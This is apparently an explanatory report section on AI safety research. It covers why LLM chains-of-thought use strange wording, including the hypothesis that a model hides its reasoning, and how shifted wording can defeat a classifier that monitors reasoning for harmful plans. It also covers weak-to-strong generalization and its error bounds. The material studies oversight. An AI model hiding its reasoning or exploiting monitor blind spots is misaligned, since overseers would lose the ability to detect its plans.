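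Odd wording doesn't necessarily reflect a new concept. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes. The model might have found a more efficient language, or it might be hiding its reasoning. Some words may have appeared by chance in successful answers and been rewarded along with them. They may also be filler that breaks up repetitive reasoning, or result from random drift or from two learned habits interfering with each other. Even a more efficient language could be shorthand for familiar ideas.

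The evidence doesn't favour deliberate hiding. A model that was hiding something would probably use odd words more when people were likely to be checking on it. But 1a3orn reports that "marinade" was less common in o3's reasoning about alignment tests (6,943 times as common as in ordinary text) than in its reasoning about science questions (8,344 times).

Comments under *The unintelligibility is ours* attribute o3's long repetitions mainly to later safety training. Words had already drifted in meaning before that stage, but one participant compared the result to a person's private notes rather than a "new alien language". Another saw no connection between strangeness and ability across companies, and found OpenAI's models far stranger than the rest. This comparison is hard to interpret because some companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable.

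A participant also cites OpenAI's report that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning was in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context. A Chinese word in an English sentence is odd, but it can express the same concept as the English word.

Ordinary wording doesn't guarantee ordinary concepts either. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable reasoning, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri and Biswas (2025) trained models on four kinds of reasoning, including summaries and verifiably correct steps. Training on unedited reasoning from DeepSeek R1 gave the best results, but people rated that reasoning the least interpretable. *Beyond Semantics* (2025)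 argues that any meaning people find in such text may be a coincidence inherited from the training data, and advises against relying on it for safety monitoring. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that even locally coherent reasoning may skip steps that only a strong model can supply.

Researchers with access to a model's activations could test the concepts more directly. If the activations at "marinade" closely resembled those at some ordinary word, and swapping the two did not change the answer, "marinade" would be a synonym. If no combination of familiar concepts could replace it, it would be more plausible that the word stood for an alien concept.

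A change in the wording of a model's reasoning is a distribution shift for a classifier that checks that reasoning for harmful plans, whether or not the concepts have changed. A probe on the activations might work better if only the wording has changed.

### When the teacher knows less than the student

Once a model surpasses its labellers' knowledge, some of its training labels will be wrong in ways the labellers can't detect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a way to study this problem without a superhuman model, by using a weaker model to label training data for a stronger one. Training on these labels might teach the strong model which of its own concepts to apply, or it might teach the model to reproduce the weak model's mistakes.

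The effect of those mistakes depends largely on what they have in common. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 10,000 passages for violence and gets 500 wrong. If the errors are random, no simple rule predicts them, so the strong model fits the labels best by applying its own concept of violence, which makes it more accurate than the supervisor. If instead the errors are all poisonings that the supervisor marked as safe, "violence other than poisoning" fits every label, and training penalises the correct concept on those 500 passages.

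Later theoretical work supports this concern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and it warns that a strong model trained for too long will fit the weak model's errors. For models that output numbers, it also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree:

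student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

Under the assumptions, if the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. Without them, the error inequality for yes-or-no verdicts allows anything from 0.06 to 0.14. The student's error could reach 0.14 if it disagreed with the teacher only where the teacher was right.

Goel and colleagues found that larger models learned more from a smaller model when the two had made different mistakes. This is encouraging, but a small model is an imperfect substitute for a person. A language model has read so much human writing that it may predict people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. A model trained on human labels could then learn the human simulator more easily than these experiments suggest.

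Developers could have specialists investigate a sample of the passages that ordinary labellers marked as safe. A toxicologist, for example, might find some poisonings that the labellers missed. Adding the corrected labels to the training data would penalise a classifier for predicting what an ordinary labeller would say. But the classifier might then learn to predict what a toxicologist would say, and miss poisons that toxicologists don't know about.
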